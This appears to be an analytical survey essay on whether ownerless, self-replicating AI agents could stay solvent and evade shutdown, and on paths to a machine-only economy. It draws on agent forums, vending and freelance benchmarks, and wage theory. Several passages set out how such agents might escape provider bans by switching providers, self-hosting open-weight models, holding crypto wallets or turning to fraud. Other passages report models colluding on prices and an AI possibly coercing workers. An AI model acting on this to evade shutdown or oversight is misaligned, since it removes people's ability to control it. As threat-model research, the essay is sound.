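The agent forum Moltbook gave researchers a first look at personas interacting on a large scale. It involved tens of thousands of agents, according to Import AI, while earlier demonstrations had mostly involved tens or hundreds. Prominent posts on 1 February included cryptocurrency scams, warnings about security flaws in OpenClaw, a proposal that agents treat Claude as a god, and reflections on how it feels to switch from Claude 4.5 Opus to the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

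It is hard to know how much of this the agents did by themselves. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes posts ranging from outright fakes by people, through heavily prompted ones, to roughly spontaneous ones, and says it was difficult to place any given post. The blog Astral Codex Ten interpreted an apparent rebellion by an agent called Eudaemon as excessive loyalty to its owner, perhaps with a person directly steering it. Eudaemon also campaigned against automatic upvoting, but the blogger could not find any sign of it, and the agent may have imagined the problem.

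The same blog also describes an agent called AI-Noon, whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. AI-Noon had begun commenting on the forum in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon apparently read these posts and adopted one of their concepts as an important part of its outlook. If so, an idea passed from one agent to another without a person relaying it. But AI-Noon did not reproduce, since Eudaemon already existed and remained a separate agent.

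Some people involved in projects around OpenClaw tried to make agents replicate, or at least to profit from the idea. Moltbunker advertised a network on which agents could copy themselves with no central gatekeeper. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers it probably a cryptocurrency scam, but expects that someone could build a working version within a year. The essay also mentions a developer who wanted to release self-replicating agents. It reports no agent that had copied itself unprompted and then kept running without an owner.

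### The weakness of a rented model

Agents that copy only their files still depend on accounts with a model provider, which can close the accounts without finding the servers where the agents run. The growth model doesn't capture this well because it assumes that people remove copies separately, whereas one provider can stop 10,000 agents at once if they all depend on it.

That advantage shrinks if the agents use several providers. Suppose 6,000 of the agents use one company and 4,000 use another, and only the first company bans them. If the 6,000 can't switch and the rest keep growing by 5% a day, the population will be back to 10,000 in about 19 days. If they can switch, the ban may hardly reduce the population. Bans would also select for agents that change providers easily, so a series of uncoordinated bans could leave a population that is harder to stop.

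In March, *Personality Self-Replicators* could treat a few companies as an effective point of control because only the most advanced models could support long-running agents. GLM-5.2 weakened that assumption in June by bringing open-weight models close to the best closed ones. Someone still has to run the model, though, so Import AI went too far in warning that providers' control over such agents would drop "to zero" once open-weight models were good enough. An agent can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can close its account just as OpenAI or Anthropic can, although there are more such companies to coordinate. If the agent runs the weights itself, every copy needs its own large download and suitable chips, so copying takes more than sending a megabyte of text.

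## Working out whether an agent could pay its way

An agent that rents its computers stops running when it can no longer pay the bill. Money also limits how fast it can spread, because a new copy needs a computer before it has earned anything. These limits depend on what a copy earns, what it pays for compute, and what it costs to set up another copy.

### An agent's budget

Let *Y* be a copy's income per day, *C* its running cost per day, and *F* the price of setting up a new copy, including whatever the new copy needs to live on until its first payment arrives. A copy stays solvent if *Y* is larger than *C*. If it saves its whole surplus, it can pay for a new copy every *F*/(*Y* − *C*) days, so its copying rate can be at most

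*b* = (*Y* − *C*)/*F*

The population grows only if *b* exceeds the removal rate *d*, which means that

*Y* > *C* + *dF*

A copy that only just covers its rent can keep itself going, but it never replaces itself before someone shuts it down.

Suppose a server with several GPUs that can run a large open-weight model rents for $20 an hour. Upkeep is then $480 a day, or $14,400 for 30 days. Suppose also that clients pay two weeks after the work is done, so a new copy needs $6,720 to get started. Finally, suppose that people remove one copy in twenty each day.

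| Income per day | Surplus per day | Time to fund a copy | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | None | Never | Each copy runs out of money |
| $600 | $120 | 56 days | Shrinks by about 3% a day |
| $816 | $336 | 20 days | Stays the same size |
| $1,200 | $720 | 9 days | Doubles every 12 days |

The agent on $600 a day covers its costs, but the population it belongs to is dying out. If payment came sooner, so that a new copy needed only two days' rent to get started, the same agent could fund a copy every eight days, and the population would double in a little over nine days.

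An agent can also pay for a model by use instead of renting a server. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). At that price, the server's daily rent of $480 would buy 9.6 million output tokens. An agent that writes much less than that each day is better off paying by use. It also pays almost nothing while it waits for work, whereas the server costs the same even when idle.

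Single tasks can be very cheap. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who test models on programming tasks in the web framework Rails, spent $75 on 63 runs with Fable 5.1. It solved the task in 58 of them, an average of $1.29 per success. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on another coding test, Claude Opus 5 cost $8.23 per task and Fable 5 cost $17.32, although they scored almost the same. An agent paying its own bills would have a strong reason to pick the cheaper model.

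Setting up a copy also costs very little if the copy is only a harness, so the agent would run out of customers long before it ran out of start-up money.

### Running a shop

The best-known attempt to let a model earn money is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude, which they named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which was good at finding suppliers but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

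The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic described in *Project Vend* (December 2025). Newer models replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claudius got better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. By the end, loss-making weeks had mostly stopped and the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

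Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. A business made up entirely of copies of one agent could have the same problem.

People still did a lot of the work. They delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. They also stepped in when it got into trouble, as when it was about to agree to a futures contract for onions, which US law has banned since 1958. An ownerless agent would be solvent only if its profit on snacks also covered its compute and the pay of everyone who helped.

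Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, which makes models easier to compare. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, introduced the simulation in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Each task was simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Agents start with $500 and pay a $2 daily fee, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

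In results from August 2026, three models ran competing simulated vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The models began coordinating their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

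That balance comes to about $31 a day. Renting a server at $20 an hour would cost $175,200 a year, so an agent would need about sixteen such vending machines to pay for it. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make $63,000 a year in a simulation without rival machines, and even that would cover little more than a third of the rent.

Paying for a model by the token looks more promising. A simulated year takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $3,000 to $5,000 at Fable 5.1's price, plus the cost of input. The agent's instructions also include a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts it, the balance is already what remains after paying for compute. Either way, a single good vending machine might earn enough to pay for a model by the token, but could not cover the rent on a whole server.

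A model that an ownerless agent could run by itself is no longer far behind at this. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 finished second, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and ahead of GPT-5.5. Each run took about 2,000 turns, so the models are much better at staying on task than they were in early 2025.

Other researchers have since built similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several for online shops and one for a supermarket. Most score an agent mainly by the money it accumulates, because a bad purchase can hurt a business long after the agent makes it.

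Andon Labs has moved from vending machines to shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease for Andon Market in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but had trouble scheduling them, and it placed large, unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags.

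In April the shop had not yet made a profit, which SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) described as normal for a new store. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put its revenue to date at only $2,000, and Backlund suggested that Luna could do each task separately but might lack "a strategic element". That is a reasonable interpretation of a few weeks of trading, but a physical shop is also a poor choice of business for an agent with no body. An agent trying to earn money online would more likely sell work it can deliver as a file.

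### Earning money from freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of that work agents can do, using 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200, while the average was $632.60. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work and whether the work is at least as good as the professional's.

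In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. Across the agents tested, about 18% of deliverables had corrupted, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate had risen to about 16% by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs developed the index with the Center, and the newest scores on its leaderboard are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Fable 5.1. The index has 240 projects, so the top two scores differ by one project.

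Some of this improvement came from the set-up. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The testers also raised the spending limit per project to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The original limit was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent trying to earn a living could use the same kind of set-up, but it would have to pay for it.

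Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *q* of projects, spends *k* dollars on each attempt and gets paid only for successes. It breaks even if the average successful project pays *k*/*q*. If each model had spent its full allowance on every project, the results would have been:

| Model | Success rate | Spending limit | Break-even price per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |
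| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |

Only Opus 4.8's cost is below the average project price of $632.60, and all three costs are far above the median price of $200. These costs are worst cases, because the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach. But agents have tended to succeed on lower-priced projects. The six projects (2.5%) that Manus completed successfully paid an average of about $287.

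Opus 5.5's success rate of 21.25% would lower the break-even price to $235 per successful project if it spent $50 per attempt. An agent that took every project would then make a small profit if its successes paid as much as Manus's did. If it spent $150 per attempt, it would lose heavily. So the best models in these tests would probably come close to breaking even if they took every freelance project.

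An agent would do much better if it chose its jobs carefully. The successes in 2025 came mainly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts, and an agent could limit itself to that kind of work. It could also look for jobs that take people a long time but are easy for a model. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer, and that current models finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours.

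To be selective, though, an agent has to judge whether its work is good enough. The Center built an automated judge from a leading model and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier agents. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An agent with similar judgement would send clients a lot of work they would refuse to pay for.

The index also leaves out some difficulties of real freelancing. The agent would have to find clients, answer their questions and pass any identity checks, which stopped every model in AISI's 2025 tests. Evaluators give an agent the next project even if it failed the last one, but clients on a freelance platform may avoid a seller whose work is usually rejected.

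Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could replace whole professions. But an ownerless agent could stay solvent without replacing a profession if it earned enough from self-contained jobs to pay its rent. For the $480-a-day server, that means about 2.4 accepted projects a day at the median price.

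### Agents with their own money

Income is useful to an agent only if it can hold and spend the money. A person or company can, for example, give it a payment card or an account with a limit. Andon Labs, whose founders discussed the project with Latent Space, did something like this with Bengt, an office agent that had its own email and phone and could spend money. Bengt made Amazon purchases for people in exchange for data to train face recognition. The money in such an arrangement still belongs to the owner, who can cut off the agent's access to it.

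A cryptocurrency wallet gives an agent more independence because software can create one without asking a bank. The wallet is essentially a secret key, and whoever has the key can spend the money. Models could already send cryptocurrency in AISI's 2025 tests. But an agent still needs sellers who accept it, and exchanging it for ordinary money usually involves a company that checks identities.

Writing about the agent forum Moltbook in *Import AI 443*, Clark asks what will happen when agents have a currency for trading with one another, and when they start offering people money for tasks. The second possibility matters more for solvency. Agents that trade only among themselves pass the same money around, and all of them still owe rent to someone outside the group. By paying people, an agent could get physical work done or fill gaps in its own skills, as Claudius did with human helpers who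 worked for free.

In September 2026, the news site Futurism reported that it had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from AI agents asking for money (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). Many offered to write articles, and others sold fact-checking or the chance to name a street. One agent, called Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its service listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. Yun called looking for work "a survival mechanic" because every action used up its token budget.

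These agents said they came from iLands, a company that calls itself a "user-generated agent network". They had not escaped from anyone. The token budget was internal to that platform, so Yun's stated fear of running out reflects a rule that people designed. Yun was also insolvent by its own account, since it had earned nothing outside the platform and somebody else was presumably paying for its compute.

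The amount requested was tiny. At Fable 5.1's price, $20 buys 400,000 output tokens, enough to run a simulated vending machine for about two days. The same $20 would pay for one hour of the multi-GPU server. Begging might keep a cheap agent running for a while if enough people felt sorry for it, but it would quickly become less effective if thousands of copies sent the same email.

### Competing with lawful firms

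Even if a rogue agent finds profitable work, it has to compete with lawful companies. Any company can run the same open-weight model, and it can also use the best closed models, buy compute in bulk and sign contracts. If a job that costs $10 in compute sells for $200, companies will notice and undercut one another until the price is close to their costs. The agent then earns little or no surplus, and without a surplus it can't pay for copies.

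Mazeika and colleagues measure this process with "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a fixed set of projects when the buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. If people would charge $200 for each of three projects and an AI system can do one of them for $10, the total falls from $600 to $410, an autoflation of about 32%. Buyers save this money only if sellers lower their prices. Until then, the seller running the model keeps the difference, and that seller could be an ownerless agent.

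The usual reply to the competition argument is that an ownerless agent pays no wages, taxes or compliance costs. This helps the agent more when these make up a larger share of a firm's costs. The invented markets below assume that competition has pushed the price down to the lawful firm's costs, and that the agent needs 30% more compute for the same work because it has a weaker model and sometimes loses an account.

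| | Mostly automated service | Service with many staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful firm's compute | $80 | $20 |
| Lawful firm's wages, taxes and compliance | $20 | $80 |
| Price | $100 | $100 |
| Ownerless agent's compute | $104 | $26 |
| Ownerless agent's result | Loses $4 | Earns $74 |

The competition argument fits the first market well. Simple coding, transcription and routine image work can become mostly automated, and a firm that has automated them pays few wages. It also pays little tax on profit, because competition leaves little profit to tax. Buyers may also prefer a seller they can sue.

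In the second market the agent has a large advantage, but it may not last. If a model can do the work without staff, a lawful firm can eventually drop its staff too, and the price will fall. The advantage persists where the law imposes a cost on firms and buyers don't care whether the seller has paid it. A buyer of advertising text may not ask whether the seller is registered for tax, but a hospital buying medical software will want to see the approvals.

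The shift between the two markets could take years, and an agent could earn well in the meantime. Agents still fail almost four in five of the index's projects, so prices for much online work probably still reflect what people charge. One agent could support itself in a small niche that no company serves. A large population would have more trouble, because its copies would compete with one another as well as with companies. Ten thousand copies, each on a server that rents for $20 an hour, would need $4.8 million a day for rent alone.

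Crime is the clearest exception to the competition argument, because lawful firms stay out of it. An agent that made its money from fraud or extortion would compete mainly with human criminals and wouldn't need to satisfy a client. But victims, banks and the police would have a reason to look for it. If that raised the removal rate in the earlier example from 5% to 20% a day, each copy would need to bring in $1,824 a day, instead of $816, to keep the population from shrinking.

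## From self-supporting agents to an economy without people

The lawful firms that could undercut an ownerless agent could also displace human workers, just by continuing to choose the cheaper way to get their work done. Several economists and AI researchers think this could end with machines producing mainly for other machines. How far this goes depends on what happens to wages, who owns the machines, and how long machines need people to build and repair them.

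### A ceiling on wages

Suppose a machine costs *c* dollars an hour and does as much work in that hour as a person does in *q* hours. An employer can then buy the equivalent of an hour of human work for *c*/*q* dollars, so the wage for that work can't stay above *c*/*q* for long. If the machine costs $4 an hour and does five hours of human work in that time, a person would have to accept 80 cents an hour or less to keep the job. A ten-hour day would then pay at most $8, too little for food and rent in most rich countries.

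The ceiling applies only to work that the machine does acceptably, which still excludes most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The cost *c* is also a market price, which can be far above the cost of electricity. If chips are scarce and other buyers would pay $200 an hour for the same machine, the ceiling rises to $40.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a general version of this result. In its model, AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. As compute expands, the economy automates all the work that growth depends on and may leave some inessential work to people. Wages then approach the opportunity cost of the compute that could replace the worker, which is what that compute would earn in its best other use.

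Wages might not move smoothly towards that level. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo expects gradual change if a shortage of hardware limits automation. If AI instead improves in sudden leaps, some workers' wages fall abruptly, while people whose tasks machines can't yet do earn large temporary premiums. Fortune compares these premiums with the high pay of electricians and plumbers on data-centre projects in 2026. Because such premiums can be temporary, they are weak evidence that a job is safe.

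### Comparative advantage and its limits

Many economists reply that people will always have some work because of comparative advantage. A worker who is worse than a machine at every task can still be worth hiring, because the machine can be used for something more valuable.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, illustrates this with a doctor. A certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, and a human doctor could produce $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient. Here *c* is $2,000 and *q* is 5, so the wage ceiling is $400. The doctor's hour is worth only $200, so the machine doesn't hold the doctor's wage down.

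The result depends on compute staying scarce. If its owners built so much that its price fell to $50, the ceiling would be $10. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and therefore its opportunity cost. Compute would always have some price, but the theory of comparative advantage doesn't determine how high.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this the main objection. Comparative advantage shows that people and machines both gain from trading, but the human share of the gain could still be too small to buy food. The essay uses a standard model of production:

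*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *aA* *L*^(*a*−1) *K*^*b*. Machines that can do any human job count as labour, so they increase *L*.

For illustration, suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with a fixed supply of land accounting for the remaining 0.1. If machines increase the labour supply tenfold and capital stays the same, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would cancel that fall. Epoch AI therefore considers it plausible that wages will rise for many years. It is pessimistic about the long run because it assumes that technological progress eventually slows and that land and energy remain limited.

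In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because the workforce would shrink until wages recovered. When machines replace people, the floor becomes the cost of running a machine, which could be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive. In its January 2025 essay, Epoch AI guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

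A low wage would matter less if everything people need became equally cheap. Machines could well make clothes and medicines very cheap, but they would compete with people for land and energy. Smith accepts this and compares it to what happened to horses, which kept a comparative advantage in pulling things. Their numbers still collapsed, because people had better uses for the urban land and human effort that horses took up. Smith argues that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of chips rather than energy.

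Smith thinks chip shortages may last, partly because the cost of a chip plant has tended to double every four years. When he republished the essay in 2026, he also presented it as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. This is a considerable concession, because good wages would then depend on such limits or on a lasting chip shortage.

Wages might also stay high if machines never become perfect substitutes for people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that this can happen even when machines could run the whole economy, as long as human work still adds something that machine work doesn't. For example, some parents might pay for a human teacher even if software taught just as well.

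### Fast growth with falling wages

The economist Robin Hanson worked out how growth and wages could move in opposite directions. He announced the first version in 1998, and Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives a fuller model. Its steady growth rate is

*g* = (*t* + *ℓn* + *mp*) / (1 − *k* − *m*)

where *t* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is the growth rate of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights *ℓ*, *m* and *k* measure how much human labour, computers and other capital contribute to production.

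Hanson sets *t* at 1% a year and *n* at 1.5%, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, so *p* is about 35%. While people do most jobs, *ℓ* is 0.25, *m* is 0.02 and *k* is 0.5, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once machines can do human work, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers. Growth rises to 45% a year because a large part of production now depends on computers, which are rapidly getting cheaper.

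At first, computers make human workers more productive, and wages rise with output. Once computers replace workers instead, wages fall as fast as computer prices. At that rate, a wage of $40 an hour would fall to 80 cents in a little over eleven years, while the economy grew about 160-fold. People who owned a constant share of the world's capital would become very rich, while those who owned nothing would lose almost all their income.

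Even in this model, wages eventually rise with the economy again if customers insist on human service in enough jobs to give human labour a weight of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months if machines do everything.

Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, mainly because he assumes that technological progress doesn't speed up. But he also assumes that machines never wear out and that manufacturers can build them instantly. The 45% figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

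### Who would buy the goods?

If machines did all the work, it might seem that companies would run out of customers, because most consumers need their wages to buy things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at about 70% of US economic output and pay for labour at about 60%.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) imagines a future in which robots run the factories and farms while nearly all people earn a living by serving or amusing other people. Money flows to the robot industries whenever people buy food, but little flows back, because robots don't buy haircuts or concert tickets. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with essential goods that nobody can afford.

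Moravec didn't expect that extreme, because the income that no longer goes to workers would go to the owners of the companies, who can spend it, and governments can tax it. He expected voters to demand a share, and suggested paying it as a pension financed by taxes on robot companies, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) similarly argues that most people could be much better off after full automation, since people also earn income from investments. But anyone without investments would depend on tax-funded payments, gifts or a government that handed out shares.

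Owners can also reinvest their profits, in which case machines and companies become the customers. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) shows how this could work by treating people and machines symmetrically. Both supply work, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and increase their numbers, which we call consumption for people and investment for machines. Machines can absorb resources without being conscious or enjoying them, so Korinek concludes that an economy made up only of machines is possible.

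Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) gives a simple example. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose ten robots produce 60 tonnes of steel a year and each new robot takes five tonnes. The robot maker can then build twelve robots, replacing ten that wear out and adding two. Both companies grow by 20% a year with no outside customers. Although a real economy would need thousands of such links, the example shows that production needs buyers but not human consumers.

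### Companies that no longer serve anyone

It is less obvious why people would let such an economy develop. Alexander imagines a maker of car batteries that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots because each change raises profits. Later, an automated fund owns the company, whose batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. The company still looks successful, although its work no longer benefits any person.

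Alexander has doubts about this. People start the first companies to serve human customers, and even a long chain of companies owning one another should end with human shareholders. A closed loop would therefore form only by accident, or through small distortions along a very long chain. If each of 100 links preserved 99% of the purpose passed to it, only about 37% of the original purpose would survive. Alexander also thinks superintelligence would probably arrive before such an economy had time to form.

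The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web". Companies that adopt software to automate management pull ahead of those that don't. Automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing begin trading mostly with one another, until they need nothing from outside the group. They provide people with cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

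Critch retells the story with different details to show that the details matter little. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Fixing or closing a single company wouldn't change the outcome, because a competitor would take its place.

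This story has a gap, because software that faithfully served each company's shareholders could warn them about the danger and spend the profits on keeping them alive. One possible answer is that checking decisions with people takes time, and a board might give up the checks because its rivals had already done so, even if every board would prefer a slower pace. The catastrophe would then result from companies failing to agree on a slower pace, and regulation could in principle prevent it. The story is more plausible if the software also serves its owners imperfectly.

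*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) explains why losing an economic role could threaten people's survival as well as their income. Workers and customers have leverage over companies because they can refuse to trade. If automated companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, a refusal would not hurt the companies. People would then be safe from the companies' pollution and use of resources only if the companies protected them for some reason other than their economic value.

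Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to governments. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while losing influence over a growing economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford basic needs. Moravec relied on voters to tax the robot companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got its revenue from AI profits and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to voters. Pensions could replace lost income for a while, but they would leave people dependent on whoever controlled the payments.

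### How long machines will need human hands

All of these stories give little detail about the point at which robots take over mines, power stations and chip plants. AI systems past that point would be self-sufficient AI, a concept from Ajeya Cotra of METR. They would have to repair their own equipment, keep the power on, mine raw materials and build more chips, so that the AI population could keep growing even if a plague killed everyone.

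In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when this might happen. Lee is a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots.

| | Ajeya Cotra | Timothy B. Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |
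| Main limit on robots | Their intelligence | Their hands, durability and repair costs |
| Unwritten knowledge in factories | AI can learn it from training or by experiment | Could take decades to recover if the workers vanished |
| Most likely route | General-purpose robots, or new technology based on biology | Specialised machines with people doing the last few per cent |

Lee's view comes largely from seeing how slowly working robots spread. About six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They seemed ready to appear everywhere, but they still aren't common, even though the company has grown a lot. A humanoid robot is much harder to build. It must grip objects without crushing them, and it isn't much use if a motor in its elbow fails every week. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable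 prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

Cotra replies that companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and suspects the robots are not very useful mainly because their control software is poor. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Cotra also thinks very capable AI might skip conventional robots by inventing small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee thinks such machines are possible but might take decades to develop.

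A rough calculation shows what Cotra's timeline would require. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. A robot running around the clock would work about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 10 million robots might be enough if they were as capable as people and rarely broke down. If they spent most of their time being repaired, 10 million would be far too few.

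The two also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on knowing how particular machines go wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, since chip plants can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. Her argument is strong for chip plants but weaker for the thousands of less profitable suppliers they depend on. She expects general-purpose robots to handle the suppliers' work.

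People did the engineering in Lee's examples, so the delays may be shorter in a world where AI does much of it. But neither Lee nor Cotra offers data showing that robots' hands and durability are improving as fast as AI software, and Cotra's ten-year estimate seems to require something close to that. Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands over the next few years. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people it still needs.

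People could lose the last resort of withholding their labour while machines still need some human workers. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this might be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of workers, who he hopes would refuse. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands. An AI system that needed only a few thousand people might find enough volunteers, or coerce them.

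### The case for a slower and more contested change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products across the economy. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

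They also expect people to stay in charge. In their view, as machines take over more tasks, more of human work will be specifying what AI should do and checking that it does. Companies will want this supervision because a system they can't control makes expensive mistakes, and regulators can require it where market pressure isn't enough. Kulveit and colleagues predict nearly the reverse, that companies that insist on close supervision will lose to those that don't.

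Both can be right at different times. As long as AI makes frequent mistakes, supervision pays for itself, as it did when people stopped Anthropic's shopkeeping agent from signing an illegal onion contract. If AI becomes more reliable than its supervisors, checking its work becomes another job subject to the wage ceiling, and companies would have a reason to automate it too, unless the law required a person to do it. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore argues strongly against a sudden transition, but is less reassuring about where a long one would end.

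In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. In these scenarios, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest disruption could come before very advanced AI exists, from conflict over its expected arrival.

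This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which voters and unions stay passive for decades, but it doesn't show that they would win. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Opposition would probably be most effective early on, while employers and governments still depended on people's work.

### Ownership without a human owner

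Property law also makes it harder for a machine economy to become independent of people. Legal systems generally let people and organisations such as companies own property, and treat AI systems as property. An agent may hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but it has no legal right to the money and can't sue a thief. As long as courts can enforce these rules, the profits of automated companies belong to their shareholders, and governments can tax those profits.

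The rules leave some room for machines, though. Moravec pointed out that companies can already own property and sign contracts, and argued that future versions of the same laws could govern companies with no human staff. Courts could still fine or dissolve them. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, although the law usually requires people to run it. Alexander imagines a wealthy donor setting up an automated foundation to support mathematics research. It would keep spending its money on that goal even if no living person shared it, but its influence would be limited by the money it had.

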